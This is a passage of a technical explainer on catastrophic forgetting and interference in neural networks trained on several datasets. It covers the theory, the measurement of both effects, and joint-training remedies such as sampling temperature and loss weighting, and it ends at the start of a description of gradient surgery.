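# Catastrophic forgetting and interference when one neural network is trained on several datasets

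## Forgetting and interference: what happens to a network trained on several datasets

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of performance on earlier data when a neural network is later trained on other data. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, recorded a typical case. A small network could tell two handwritten digits apart with 99% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to about 16% within the tens of training steps it took to learn a second pair. That is far worse than guessing, presumably because the network had learned to use the same two outputs for the new digits. Interference, or negative transfer, occurs when a network does worse on one dataset because it is training on others at the same time. People often call this forgetting too, but it has different causes and remedies.

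A neural network is a long formula whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. The loss measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones. The gradient is the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest, so each training step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. The learning rate, $\eta$, controls how far they move. Computing the gradient on the whole dataset at every step would be slow, so each step estimates it from a small random sample, called a batch.

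Interference and forgetting differ in what the training batches contain. Interference occurs in joint training, where the batches draw on all the datasets. In sequential training, the network learns one dataset after another, usually without access to the earlier ones, and forgetting can occur because the gradient no longer reflects dataset A once training moves on to dataset B. Researchers measure both effects against a single-dataset baseline, which is the same network trained on only one dataset.

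Strictly speaking, only sequential training produces forgetting. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation, a penalty on changing the weights that mattered most to earlier data. They tie catastrophic forgetting specifically to sequential training, and write that with interleaved data "forgetting does not occur", because training can then fit the weights to all the tasks jointly. (A "task" in this literature is, near enough, a dataset with its own labels.)

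Fitting one network to all the datasets jointly is a compromise, and even the best available compromise may be worse for each dataset than a separate network. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) note in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* that learning many tasks at once sometimes gives worse results than learning them individually. Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021) say in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning* that naively training everything together often degrades performance. This is interference rather than forgetting in the strict sense, because the old data is in the batches throughout training.

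Early papers called catastrophic forgetting "catastrophic interference", and many later ones use "interference" for harm in either sequential or joint training. Distinguishing the two problems is useful in practice because a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. Replay, which mixes some earlier data into later training, is an obvious remedy for forgetting, but it would add nothing in joint training, where the batches already draw on all the datasets.

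### Sums learned in sequence

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported the effect in 1989 in a network that did arithmetic. According to Hetherington and Seidenberg's *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (1989), the network had 28 input units that coded two digits and an operation, 50 hidden units, and 24 output units that coded the answer. It learned all the sums when McCloskey and Cohen drew them at random from the full set. They then tried an order closer to the one in which a child meets sums. They trained the network on the 17 sums that contain a one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it made no mistakes, and then only on the 17 sums that contain a two.

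After one pass through the twos sums, the network's accuracy on the ones sums fell from 100% to 57%, and to 30% after a second. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of work, reports that accuracy fell to 20% within five passes, 1% after another five, and 0% by the fifteenth. This happened even though the two sets overlapped, since both include 1+2 and 2+1.

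Hetherington and Seidenberg rebuilt the network without the overlap and got the same collapse, from 16 correct sums to an average of 8.6 after one pass and 2.8 after five. They doubted that the network had really lost the sums, so they retrained it on the ones sums mixed with the threes, which were new to it. It relearned the ones faster than it learned the threes. Accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% after three passes and 97.5% after five. A drop in accuracy can therefore overstate the damage, because weights that give wrong answers may still be close to weights that give right ones. French adds that later work also found forgetting that was not so easily reversed.

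Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, trained networks on items one after another and then tested them, as in standard memory experiments. These networks too rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. A second defect was that their ability to tell studied items from unstudied ones either declined with learning or went up and down.

The suddenness of the forgetting bothered psychologists, because people who learn a second list of word pairs lose the first list gradually. French attributes the forgetting to the single set of shared weights, which also lets these networks generalise from the examples they have seen. Training on each sum with a two in it adjusts the same connections that produce the answers to the sums with a one.

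### What one step on B does to A

How much a step costs is a matter of simple calculus. Write $L_A$ and $L_B$ for the losses on the two datasets, and $g_A$ and $g_B$ for their gradients at the current weights. A step on B changes the weights by $-\eta g_B$. Expanding $L_A$ to second order around the current weights gives

$$\Delta L_A \;\approx\; -\eta\, g_A\cdot g_B \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_B^{\top} H_A\, g_B .$$

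$H_A$ is the Hessian of $L_A$, the table of its second derivatives, and it records how quickly A's gradient changes as the weights move.

The sign of the slope term, $-\eta\, g_A\cdot g_B$, depends on the angle between the two gradients. A step on B lowers A's loss if the dot product is positive, meaning the gradients are less than 90° apart, and raises it if the dot product is negative. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, use the sign of the dot product to define transfer (positive) and interference (negative) between two training examples. Because the dot product is symmetric, if a step on B raises A's loss, then to first order a step on A also raises B's loss.

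The curvature term, $\tfrac12\eta^2\, g_B^{\top}H_A g_B$, measures how sharply A's loss curves along the direction in which training on B moves the weights. This term is not symmetric between A and B, because A's loss may curve sharply where B's is nearly flat.

With a small learning rate, the slope term dominates wherever $g_A$ is well away from zero, because the curvature term shrinks with $\eta^2$. In joint training, $g_A$ is usually well away from zero. The weights settle where the sum of the losses stops falling, which is where the two gradients cancel, $g_A = -g_B$. Unless both gradients are zero there, they point in opposite directions, and any small step that improves the fit to B worsens the fit to A.

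In sequential training, by contrast, training on B begins after training on A has finished, so $g_A$ is zero or close to it and the slope term is negligible whatever the direction of $g_B$. The effect of the first step on A's loss therefore depends on the curvature term. At a minimum of $L_A$ this term cannot be negative, so the step on B may leave A's loss unchanged, if it runs along a flat direction of that loss, but it cannot reduce it.

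After that first step, $g_A$ is no longer zero, so both terms contribute again. It is simpler to treat the whole run on B as one displacement $\delta$ from A's minimum. A's loss then rises by a total of about $\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H_A\,\delta$, as long as the second-order expansion holds.

### An example with two weights

Take a "network" with just two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the losses

$$L_A = \tfrac12\left[10\,(w_1-1)^2 + 0.1\,w_2^2\right], \qquad L_B = \tfrac12\,(w_1+w_2-3)^2 .$$

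Dataset A constrains $w_1$ tightly to 1 (curvature 10) and $w_2$ loosely to 0 (curvature 0.1). Dataset B constrains only their sum, so every point on the line $w_1+w_2=3$ fits it perfectly.

Training on A ends at (1, 0). When training switches to B, the gradient of B's loss at that point is (−2, −2), so both weights rise by equal amounts until they reach (2, 1). B's loss is then zero and A's is 5.05, of which 5.00 comes from $w_1$.

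Over the first two steps, the main source of the increase in A's loss shifts from the curvature term to the slope term. With $\eta = 0.1$, the first step goes to (1.2, 0.2) and raises A's loss by 0.202, all from the curvature term. The second step raises it by another 0.452, of which 0.323 comes from the slope term, because A's gradient has grown from zero to (2, 0.02).

Joint training minimises $L_A + L_B$ instead and ends near (1.02, 1.80).

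| Training | End point | $L_A$ | $L_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | (1, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| A, then B | (2, 1) | 5.05 | 0 |
| A and B jointly | (1.02, 1.80) | 0.164 | 0.016 |

The 5.05 results from forgetting, and the 0.164 and 0.016 result from interference. Each loss can reach zero alone, but only the weights (1, 0) fit A perfectly, and B's loss there is 2. No setting of the weights brings both losses to zero, so a better optimiser or a longer run would not remove the interference.

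Almost all of the 5.05 loss on A was avoidable, because the point (1, 2) also fits B perfectly and raises A's loss by only 0.2. Sequential training doesn't find this point because B's gradient contains no information about which weight matters for A. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that a large network probably has a solution for B close to its solution for A, since many settings of the weights perform equally well.

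When the order is reversed, with training on B first and then on A to convergence, training ends at (1, 0) with B's loss at 2, so B is forgotten instead of A. In this sense, forgetting depends on the order of training. Across several image datasets, Kwapong found that the forgetting of A matched the gap in A's loss between the two orders almost exactly (rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00), but conceded that this is nearly true by construction, because the network ends near the optimum of whichever dataset comes last.

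### Slope and curvature in real networks

The formula is exact for the two-weight losses because they are quadratic. In a real network the curvature changes as the weights move, so the same account has to be tested by experiment. Kwapong trained small networks on one pair of image classes (A) and then on another (B), and split the early damage into its slope and curvature parts. When a network had learned A to about 97–99% accuracy, the leftover gradient on A was only 2–7% the size of the gradient on B. In these cases, curvature made up 65–75% of the early damage when forgetting was slow and about 90% when it was fast.

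In a small convolutional network that reached only 78% on the old pair, A, slope caused 57% of the damage in the slow setting, where the leftover gradient on A was 94% as large as the gradient on B. So curvature decides what a network forgets only if the network has properly learned A first.

In these experiments, how fast the network forgot depended on its output layer. Forgetting was slow when each pair of classes had its own two outputs and fast when all pairs shared the same two. For handwritten digits, accuracy dropped by an average of 1.3 points with separate outputs and 35.0 points with shared ones.

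*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) applies the same expansion to large pretrained models. Pretraining usually runs long enough that the gradient is small by the end, so curvature is again the main source of forgetting in later training.

There is a puzzle here. In a trained network only a tiny fraction of directions have high curvature, and a random displacement would almost entirely miss them. One might expect training on B to miss them too, and forgetting to be mild. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, found otherwise. Nearly 10% of the update from new training fell within the 0.06% of directions where the old loss curved most. This alignment made forgetting roughly a thousand times worse than a random change of the same size would have. It appeared even when the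 old dataset was images and the new one was text for sentiment analysis. (By their measure the two-weight example scores exactly 1, no worse than random, so it rather flatters real networks.)

The proposed explanation is that training on A leaves the weight matrices effectively low-rank, meaning they pass signals along only a few directions. A's curvature and B's gradients both pass through those matrices, so they end up in the same small subspace. The proof covers deep linear networks, which lack the nonlinear steps of ordinary ones. In ordinary networks, the alignment has been measured, but the explanation is only a plausible extension of the proof.

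In joint training, it is harder to tell from the gradients whether tasks interfere. *CRLoMTL* (2026), which proposes a method for training on several tasks, describes a negative dot product between task gradients as a common indicator of conflict. But Yu and colleagues point out that conflicting gradients do no harm on their own, since their average is still the right direction for lowering the total loss. They argue that the harm arises when the gradients also differ greatly in size and the loss curves sharply. The larger gradient then dominates the step, and the curvature makes the step lower the dominant task's loss less, and raise the other task's loss more, than one would expect from the slopes alone. In this kind of interference, training fails to reach a good compromise between the tasks, and changes to the training procedure can help. The two-weight example shows the other kind, where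 some performance is lost even though training reaches the best compromise.

*MTV* (2026), a study of an image network trained with several objectives, found that adding objectives caused no clear trade-offs, even though the gradients disagreed in 16–24% of batches for the four pairs of objectives it reports. On average, the gradients agreed. Training on all the objectives from the start beat adding them one by one, by 3.5 points on the ImageNet classification benchmark and 4.6 on ADE20K, a scene-labelling benchmark.

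Besides conflicting gradients, *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) lists two usual reasons that mixing datasets can hurt: the datasets need different internal representations, or they differ greatly in size, so the larger supplies most of the updates. Fifty and colleagues measure $\Delta L_A$ directly, without identifying its cause. During joint training, they apply one task's gradient step to the shared weights, record the relative change in every other task's loss, and average over the run. This captures the effects of both slope and curvature but requires extra computation.

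### Stability and plasticity

Forgetting and interference are part of an older problem that French calls the stability–plasticity problem: how to build a system that responds to new input without being radically disrupted by it. The problem applies to any model of memory. A network with frozen weights is perfectly stable but learns nothing. Plain sequential training is fully plastic, and in the two-weight example it raises the loss on A to 5.05.

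Learning B less thoroughly still leaves a much higher total loss than joint training. Halfway along the path, at (1.5, 0.5), A's loss is 1.26 and B's is 0.5. The lowest total anywhere on the path is about 1.43, roughly eight times the 0.18 that joint training reaches. Penalising movement equally in both weights does no better, since it only selects a different stopping point on the same straight line. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the equivalent in a real network trained on scrambled digit images. With an equal penalty on every weight, performance on the old task degraded much less, but the network could no longer learn the new one properly.

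Leaving that line requires some information about which weights A depends on. Sharing fewer weights can also reduce interference, but Riemer and colleagues object that two examples can interfere only through the weights they share, and learning one can improve the other only through those same weights. If each dataset had its own weights, there would be no interference, but a small dataset would gain nothing from a large one.

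## How to measure what each dataset loses

Most of the effort in measuring what each dataset loses goes into making a fair comparison with a baseline trained on that dataset alone. The measured loss will be too small if the baseline is poorly tuned and too large if it scored unusually well by chance.

### Baselines and test sets

A baseline network should first be trained on each dataset alone, with as much tuning as the shared network gets. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, used a good protocol for this. They searched over training settings, kept those with the best validation score, and ran each network with three random seeds, which determine details such as the starting weights and batch order. The single-dataset and joint networks used the same optimiser and number of steps. Each joint step summed the losses from all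 the datasets, so the joint network saw roughly as much of each dataset as that dataset's baseline did. If the datasets instead share a batch of fixed size, the joint network sees fewer examples from each dataset per step than the baseline did, and part of the gap in their scores may come from undertraining.

Several seeds are necessary because the results of joint training can vary widely between seeds. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* used five seeds to train networks that predict an alloy's electrical resistivity, its hardness and whether it can form a glass. For hardness, the baseline's R² (the share of the variation that the network predicts) was 0.832, with a standard deviation of 0.009 between seeds. Joint training lowered R² to 0.724 and raised the standard deviation to 0.078, so a single joint run could easily have shown a loss of 0.03 or of 0.19.

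Each dataset also needs its own test set, plus a validation set for tuning and for choosing when to stop training. A pooled score would be nearly useless for the alloys, because resistivity has 65 times as many samples as hardness. Choosing the metric in advance also helps, because joint training can improve one metric and worsen another. One jointly trained alloy network found 72.2% of the glass-forming alloys, against 61.7% for the baseline, but it also produced more false positives, and its AUC, which does not depend on the cut-off, fell from 0.923 to 0.912.

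Regular tests on every dataset during training can reveal changes that a single test at the end would miss. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer (the type of network behind language models) on invented biographies, then only on biographies of new people. Recall of one set of old facts collapsed, partly recovered although those facts never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined, so the result of a single test would have depended on when it was run.

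### The accuracy matrix

For sequential training, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, arrange the scores in a matrix $R$, where $R_{i,j}$ is the test accuracy on dataset $j$ after training stage $i$. With $T$ datasets, average accuracy is the mean of the last row, and backward transfer is the mean change in each earlier dataset's score since the network finished learning it:

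$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} R_{T,j}, \qquad \text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j}-R_{j,j}\right).$$

A large negative backward transfer is catastrophic forgetting. A positive value means that later training improved the earlier datasets.

Joint training has no stages, so the corresponding measure is the joint gap, which is the jointly trained network's score on a dataset minus the baseline's score. Here is an invented example with three datasets.

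| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 90 | – | – |
| After stage 2 | 70 | 88 | – |
| After stage 3 | 60 | 75 | 85 |
| Joint training | 88 | 86 | 87 |
| Single-dataset baseline | 90 | 89 | 87 |

Average accuracy after stage 3 is 73.3. Accuracy on dataset 1 has fallen 30 points since stage 1, and accuracy on dataset 2 has fallen 13 since stage 2, so backward transfer is (−30 − 13)/2 = −21.5. The joint gaps are −2, −3 and 0, with a mean of −1.7. In this example, forgetting lowers accuracy far more than interference does. Any report should include the separate figures for each dataset, because a mean can hide a large loss on one dataset.

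Backward transfer doesn't measure how well the network learned each dataset in the first place. Dataset 2 ends 14 points below its baseline of 89. Forgetting accounts for 13 of those points, and the network was already one point short at stage 2, with 88. The shortfall can be much larger. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a small network on 20 sets of handwritten digits, each rotated by a different angle. With one pass through each set, backward transfer was only −0.08, but final average accuracy was 0.53. With five passes, backward transfer was −0.40 and final average accuracy was 0.43. Working back from these figures, accuracy on each set just after training on it averaged about 0.61 with one pass and 0.81 with five. The network trained with one pass forgot less largely because it had learned less. Training on the shuffled data from all 20 sets reached 0.83 with one pass and 0.89 with five.

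The matrix can have more than one row per training stage. Testing the model every few hundred steps makes each column a learning curve, and the same layout then works for joint training.

### Gradient cosine and conflict rate

Scores can establish that a dataset has lost something, but not why. Many researchers look next at the gradients. The gradient cosine of datasets A and B is

$$\cos(g_A, g_B) = \frac{g_A\cdot g_B}{\lVert g_A\rVert\,\lVert g_B\rVert},$$

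computed over the shared weights only. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. The gradient conflict rate is the fraction of measurements in which the cosine is negative. *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (2026) counts over recorded training steps. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UniMergeTrack*, instead stopped every 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and compared 1,000 sets of random batches at fixed weights.

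The one-step formula predicts that a small step on B will raise A's loss when the cosine is negative. This prediction held up well in *Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models* (Zhang and Tang, 2026), which studied a model that both answers questions about images and generates images. The average cosine between the two tasks was −0.13, and the predicted and observed changes in the question-answering loss correlated at 0.84.

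Gradient conflict does not reliably predict the final test score. Mueller and colleagues trained three image-classification tasks alongside many sets of companion tasks. More conflict went with sharper curvature and other signs of harder optimisation, but had almost no correlation with test accuracy. One task, classifying fish, did best with the companions whose gradients agreed with it least. *ForkMerge* (2023) found that negative transfer and gradient conflict can each occur without the other. Wang and colleagues measured persistent conflicts in a network that tracks objects in video, yet joint training beat separate training on both benchmarks they compared (59.9 against 58.8, and 62.7 against 62.2).

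Zhang and Cheng (2026) report a more favourable result in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*. They predicted properties of molecules and found a correlation of 0.71 between gradient cosine and the benefit of training two tasks together. But they argue that the cosine shows how tasks are related only if the tasks share inputs. When they reduced the overlap between two tasks' molecules below about 30%, the cosine no longer tracked the correlation between the properties. This may explain the disagreement with Mueller and colleagues, whose image tasks had no images in common. Separately collected datasets also rarely share many inputs. For such datasets, the cosine still predicts the effect of the next step, because the one-step formula doesn't require shared inputs, but it is weak evidence that two datasets are incompatible.

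The conflict rate also needs a control. Comparing pairs of batches from the same dataset gives a rough idea of how much of the rate is noise. Two unrelated gradients conflict about half the time by chance, and noise from small batches pushes the rate towards 50%. The rate also counts a cosine of −0.01 the same as one of −0.9. Late in joint training, the datasets' gradients oppose each other even when the weights are a good compromise, because the weights settle where the gradients cancel.

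Neither measure reflects the gradients' lengths, so the ratio of those lengths is worth recording too. In *MTV*, the longer gradient was only 1.2 to 2.0 times the length of the shorter, and the average cosines were between 0.14 and 0.27, which fits the lack of a clear trade-off between its objectives.

### From symptom to cause

Comparing the training loss on each dataset with its baseline's gives a more useful clue. If the loss is higher, the shared network is failing to fit the data. If the loss is just as low but the test score is worse, the network fits the data but generalises badly.

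| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss stays high on two datasets, mainly on inputs that look alike | Conflicting labels | Tell the network which dataset each input comes from; the gap should close |
| Training loss is above baseline on every dataset | Too little capacity | Widen the shared network and the baselines alike; the gap should shrink |
| Training loss is above baseline on the small dataset only | One dataset dominates | Cut the large dataset down, keeping the number of steps; the small one should recover |
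| On a small dataset, training loss keeps falling while the validation score peaks and then declines | Overfitting | Train the baseline for as many passes; it should peak and decline too |
| An old dataset's score drops soon after the training data changes | Forgetting | Rerun from the last checkpoint before the change with the old data kept in; the drop should disappear |

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato raise the possibility that labels conflict, meaning that the same input needs different answers in two datasets. The network cannot get both right unless it knows which dataset the input came from. Mueller and colleagues created an extreme case by splitting a set of clothing images in two and scrambling the labels of one half. Compared with training on the intact half alone, adding the scrambled half made the network worse on the intact half, while adding the same images with their correct labels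 made it better.

The alloy study is an example of dominance. The R² for hardness was 0.668 with all 52,388 resistivity samples, 0.866 with 5,000, and 0.830 with only 1,000, which is almost exactly the baseline. The average gradient cosine between the two tasks was −0.0002, so checking only for conflicting gradients would have missed the problem.

Some cases don't fit any of these rows. Mueller and colleagues found that joint networks often generalised better or worse than baselines with the same training loss, and that the difference appeared within a few epochs. None of the properties they measured, including sharpness and how much the gradients varied between examples, explained which tasks gained or lost.

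### Two recent diagnoses

Ali, Basir and colleagues (2026), in *HUMAID-NER*, trained one network to mark the names and quantities in tweets about disasters and to sort each tweet into one of ten categories. Both training losses fell throughout. The validation score for sorting (macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and averages over the categories) peaked at 0.748 in epoch 3 and fell to 0.734 by epoch 15, while the score for marking rose from 0.711 to 0.873.

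Ali and colleagues blame the dominance of marking over sorting, since marking supplies up to 2,688 training signals per tweet and sorting only one. This is plausible, but the loss for marking is an average over the words, so the count is weak evidence of the relative sizes of the gradients, which they did not measure. When they let training adjust the weights of the two losses, both weights settled at about the same value, which would be unexpected if marking had dominated. A falling training loss with a declining validation score is also the standard sign of overfitting. Training the same network on sorting alone for 15 epochs would help distinguish dominance from overfitting, but they instead compare their results with published scores for networks trained on a larger set of tweets. They also ran each configuration only once.

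Zhang and Tang did compare joint with single-task training, over several seeds. Joint training scored lower on all five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Single-task | Joint | Joint gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (naming objects that aren't there) | 86.90 | 86.20 | −0.70 |
| MM-Vet (complex questions about images) | 42.02 | 39.80 | −2.22 |
| MMMU (expert-level questions about images) | 38.48 | 36.30 | −2.18 |
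| GenEval (generated images match the prompt) | 74 | 73 | −1 |
| DPG-Bench (images match long prompts) | 83.41 | 82.63 | −0.78 |

They decline to call any of these drops catastrophic forgetting, a term they reserve for a substantial and lasting loss of earlier abilities, and the differences on POPE and GenEval are too small to establish a real loss on their own. In the terms used here, the drops are mild interference. Even that label is tentative, because it is unclear whether the joint and single-task networks had the same amount of further training. On the first four benchmarks, the joint scores are identical to those the paper lists for JanusPro, the released model used as the starting point.

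### Testing whether the knowledge survives

A score can also collapse while the network retains most of what it learned. In the simplest case, only the output format has changed. A language model that has learned to answer in full sentences may fail a test that accepts only a single letter, so it is worth reading some of the wrong answers before diagnosing why the score fell. Palit and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the prompt was enough to restore lost abilities.

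A misaligned last layer is harder to spot. The earlier layers turn each input into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer converts these into an answer. If new training shifts the features, the old last layer produces wrong answers, even if the features still distinguish the old inputs. Palit and colleagues found that training on new facts pushed the features of all the old facts in roughly the same direction, towards the new answers. In a simplified model, the correct answer still ranked first among the old answers for most of the old facts, even at the lowest point of the collapse in accuracy. In a transformer, subtracting the common shift eliminated the collapse. The slow decline that followed was a real loss, caused by changes specific to each fact.

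The standard test, called a linear probe, is to freeze every layer except the last, train a new last layer on the old dataset's training examples, and score it on the old test set. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) defines representation forgetting as the drop in probe accuracy between checkpoints from before and after the new training. In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026), an image network's accuracy on its first task collapsed completely, but probe accuracy fell only from 0.616 to 0.468, which is 76% of its earlier value. Probe accuracy on the three earlier blocks of layers did not fall, so the damage was concentrated near the output.

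That 76% probably overstates how much survived, because a probe can do fairly well on features that owe nothing to the old dataset. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) includes a network trained without one class of images, and a probe still recognised 45% of that class. The remedy is a third measurement, taken before the network ever learns the dataset. The surviving share of what it learned is then

$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}-P_{\text{before}}}{P_{\text{learned}}-P_{\text{before}}},$$

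where $P_{\text{before}}$, $P_{\text{learned}}$ and $P_{\text{after}}$ are the probe's accuracies before the network learns the dataset, just after it has, and after the later training. If $P_{\text{before}}$ had been 0.40 in the example above, the surviving share would be 31% instead of 76%. The correction can remove the effect entirely: in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025), probe accuracy quickly fell back to its level before the network had learned the task. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) reports an intermediate result. Realigning the features with a linear map restored most of the old accuracy, but for all but one of the training methods it tested, some of the loss remained.

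For language models, brief retraining can replace the probe if the retraining examples do not reveal the test answers. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people and then trained it on 20,000 new ones. Accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. They then retrained the model for one epoch on questions about half of the original people, and accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100%. It was still 96% when they repeated the test at the end of the new training. The retraining contained no facts about the people in the test, so the model must have retained those facts.

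## Training on all the datasets at once

Joint training requires deciding how to handle contradictory labels, how often to draw from each dataset, how to weight the losses, and how much of the network the datasets should share. Contradictory labels come first because neither sampling nor loss weighting can fix them, and extra capacity comes last because a larger network needs more computation every time it is used.

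### Contradictory labels

When two datasets label the same input differently, a network trained with a squared-error loss learns to predict a weighted average of the two labels, which matches neither. Some contradictions are just differences in convention, such as inches against centimetres, or whether a van counts as a car. It is best to convert those labels to one convention before training. For the rest, the network needs some indication of which dataset's label to predict.

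One way to let the network treat the datasets differently is to add a dataset label to the input. Yu and colleagues write such a network as $f(y \mid x, z_i)$, where $z_i$ is a code for dataset $i$, for instance a list of zeros with a single one in position $i$. The other way is to give each dataset its own output layer on top of the shared layers. Separate output layers are the natural choice when the answers differ in form, such as a number for one dataset and a category for another. A label in the input lets the earlier layers treat the datasets differently too.

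The two-weight example shows what this can achieve. Add a third weight, $w_3$, that only B uses:

$$L_B = \tfrac12\,(w_1+w_2+w_3-3)^2 .$$

A's loss does not change. Both losses now reach zero at (1, 0, 2), where joint training ends, so the interference disappears. A dataset label has this effect in a linear network. The label is an input that equals 1 for B and 0 for A, and $w_3$ is its weight.

Sequential training still causes forgetting, but less of it. When training switches to B at (1, 0, 0), the network could fit B by changing $w_3$ alone. But the gradient of B's loss is the same for all three weights, so each rises by 2/3. A's loss ends at 2.24, compared with 5.05 without the extra weight.

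Someone has to supply a dataset label whenever the network is used, and an input from a new source has no correct label. Dataset labels also don't correct noisy annotations. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit the Imbalance Optimization in Multi-task Learning*, corrupted the annotations of a synthetic indoor-scene dataset that has three tasks for every image. The average score fell by about 17% for single-task networks and by a similar amount for the joint network, so the noise did not widen the gap between them.

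### How often to draw from each dataset

Most people set the sampling shares with one formula. If dataset $i$ has $n_i$ examples, its share of the draws is

$$p_i = \frac{n_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j n_j^{1/T}} .$$

The number $T$ is called the temperature. At $T=1$ the shares are proportional to dataset size, and as $T$ grows they approach equality. Here is its effect on datasets of 1,000,000 and 10,000 examples over a million draws.

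| $T$ | Small set's share | Passes through the small set | Passes through the large set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 9% | 9 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 28% | 28 | 0.72 |
| Equal shares | 50% | 50 | 0.50 |

At $T=1$ the small dataset hardly affects training, and its training and validation losses both stay high. At $T=5$ the network trains on each small-set example about 28 times before finishing one pass through the large set. It usually overfits the small set, whose validation loss starts to rise while the large set's is still falling. The number of passes through the small set is therefore a better guide than $T$. A sensible upper limit is the number of passes after which a baseline trained only on the small set starts to overfit.

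*MedVision* (2025) applies the formula to 110,000 detection examples and two other medical-imaging tasks with 5,500 each, where proportional sampling would take about 91% of the draws from detection. *Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following* (2026) compares shares set by hand with those from $T=2$, which are proportional to the square root of dataset size. Shares set by hand can reflect a task's importance as well as its size, so an auxiliary task can get fewer draws than its size would give it.

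High temperatures can easily cause overfitting. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, trained a translation network on 40 million English–French sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian ones. At $T=3$ and $T=5$, it overfitted the Romanian before it had finished learning the French. Yet Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, got their best results on nearly the same data with about 30% Romanian, which corresponds to $T\approx5$. They kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which probably explains much of the difference, because early stopping makes a high temperature much safer.

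Another option is to change $T$ during training. Li and colleagues start at $T=5$ so that the network learns the small datasets quickly, then drop to $T=1$ before it overfits them. Compared with $T=1$ throughout, this raised translation quality for the small languages by 3.1 points of BLEU (a score for overlap with reference translations) and lowered it for the large ones by 0.2. Compared with $T=5$ throughout, it did as well on the small languages and 1.5 points better on the large ones.

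Patil, Belt and colleagues (2025) recommend the opposite order, with $T$ rising from 1 to 5, in *Using Temperature Sampling to Effectively Train Robot Learning Policies on Imbalanced Datasets*. They fine-tuned a robot-control model on four groups of tasks, the largest about three times the size of the smallest. The average success rate was 76% at $T=1$, 77% at a constant $T=5$ and 85% with the rising schedule. In a second, much more unbalanced simulation, the rising schedule did better than a falling one on the rare tasks (31% against 24%) but worse on the common ones (12% against 17%). The two studies differ in data, model and length of training, so it is unclear which order is better in general.

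### Weighting the losses

Joint training usually minimises a weighted sum of the datasets' losses, $\sum_i w_i L_i$. On average, doubling a dataset's weight has the same effect as drawing from it twice as often. Li and colleagues proved that the two methods are equivalent when each step uses the full data, but that weighting gives noisier gradients when each step uses a random batch.

The table's datasets show why. Imitating $T=5$ with loss weights, while sampling in proportion to size, requires a weight of about 29 on each example from the small set. Only 27% of batches of 32 would contain such an example, and those batches would change the network's parameters sharply. The updates would be right on average but erratic from step to step. In one translation experiment, Li and colleagues measured a variance in gradient length of 2.25 with weighting and 0.62 with sampling. Sampling also converged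 faster, although both methods eventually reached the same validation loss.

It therefore makes sense to correct for dataset size by sampling and to use loss weights for other differences, such as importance and scale. A loss in squared millimetres, for example, is a million times the same loss in squared metres. Weights are also the only option when each example has labels for several tasks, because every sampled example then includes all the tasks.

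A simple way to correct for scale is to divide each loss by its typical size. *Multi Task Denoiser Training for Solving Linear Inverse Problems* (2025) describes tasks with small losses that stopped contributing early in training, and tests weighting each task by one divided by its loss from a previous run. But the size of a loss doesn't reliably indicate its influence, since adding a constant to a loss makes it larger without changing its gradient. *D2ML* (2026), on a network for drug screening, reports that one of three kinds of data supplied 82.2% of the total loss but only 14.5% of the summed gradient lengths in the shared layers. Dividing by the loss would have further weakened data that already had little influence.

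Gradient length on the shared parameters is a more direct measure, but the most dependable method is still to try several loss weights and compare validation scores. *Enhancing Scientific Named Entity Recognition via Large Language Models* (2026) does this for an auxiliary task and uses a weight of 0.10 for two datasets and 0.07 for a third. Much smaller weights brought little benefit. Too large a weight risks pulling training towards the auxiliary task, so the main task's score drops while the auxiliary loss keeps improving.

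### Gradient surgery

Around 2020, many researchers tried to remove interference by editing the gradients instead of choosing weights. The best-known method is PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients"), by Yu and colleagues. At each step it works as follows:

1. Compute a separate gradient for each dataset on the shared weights.
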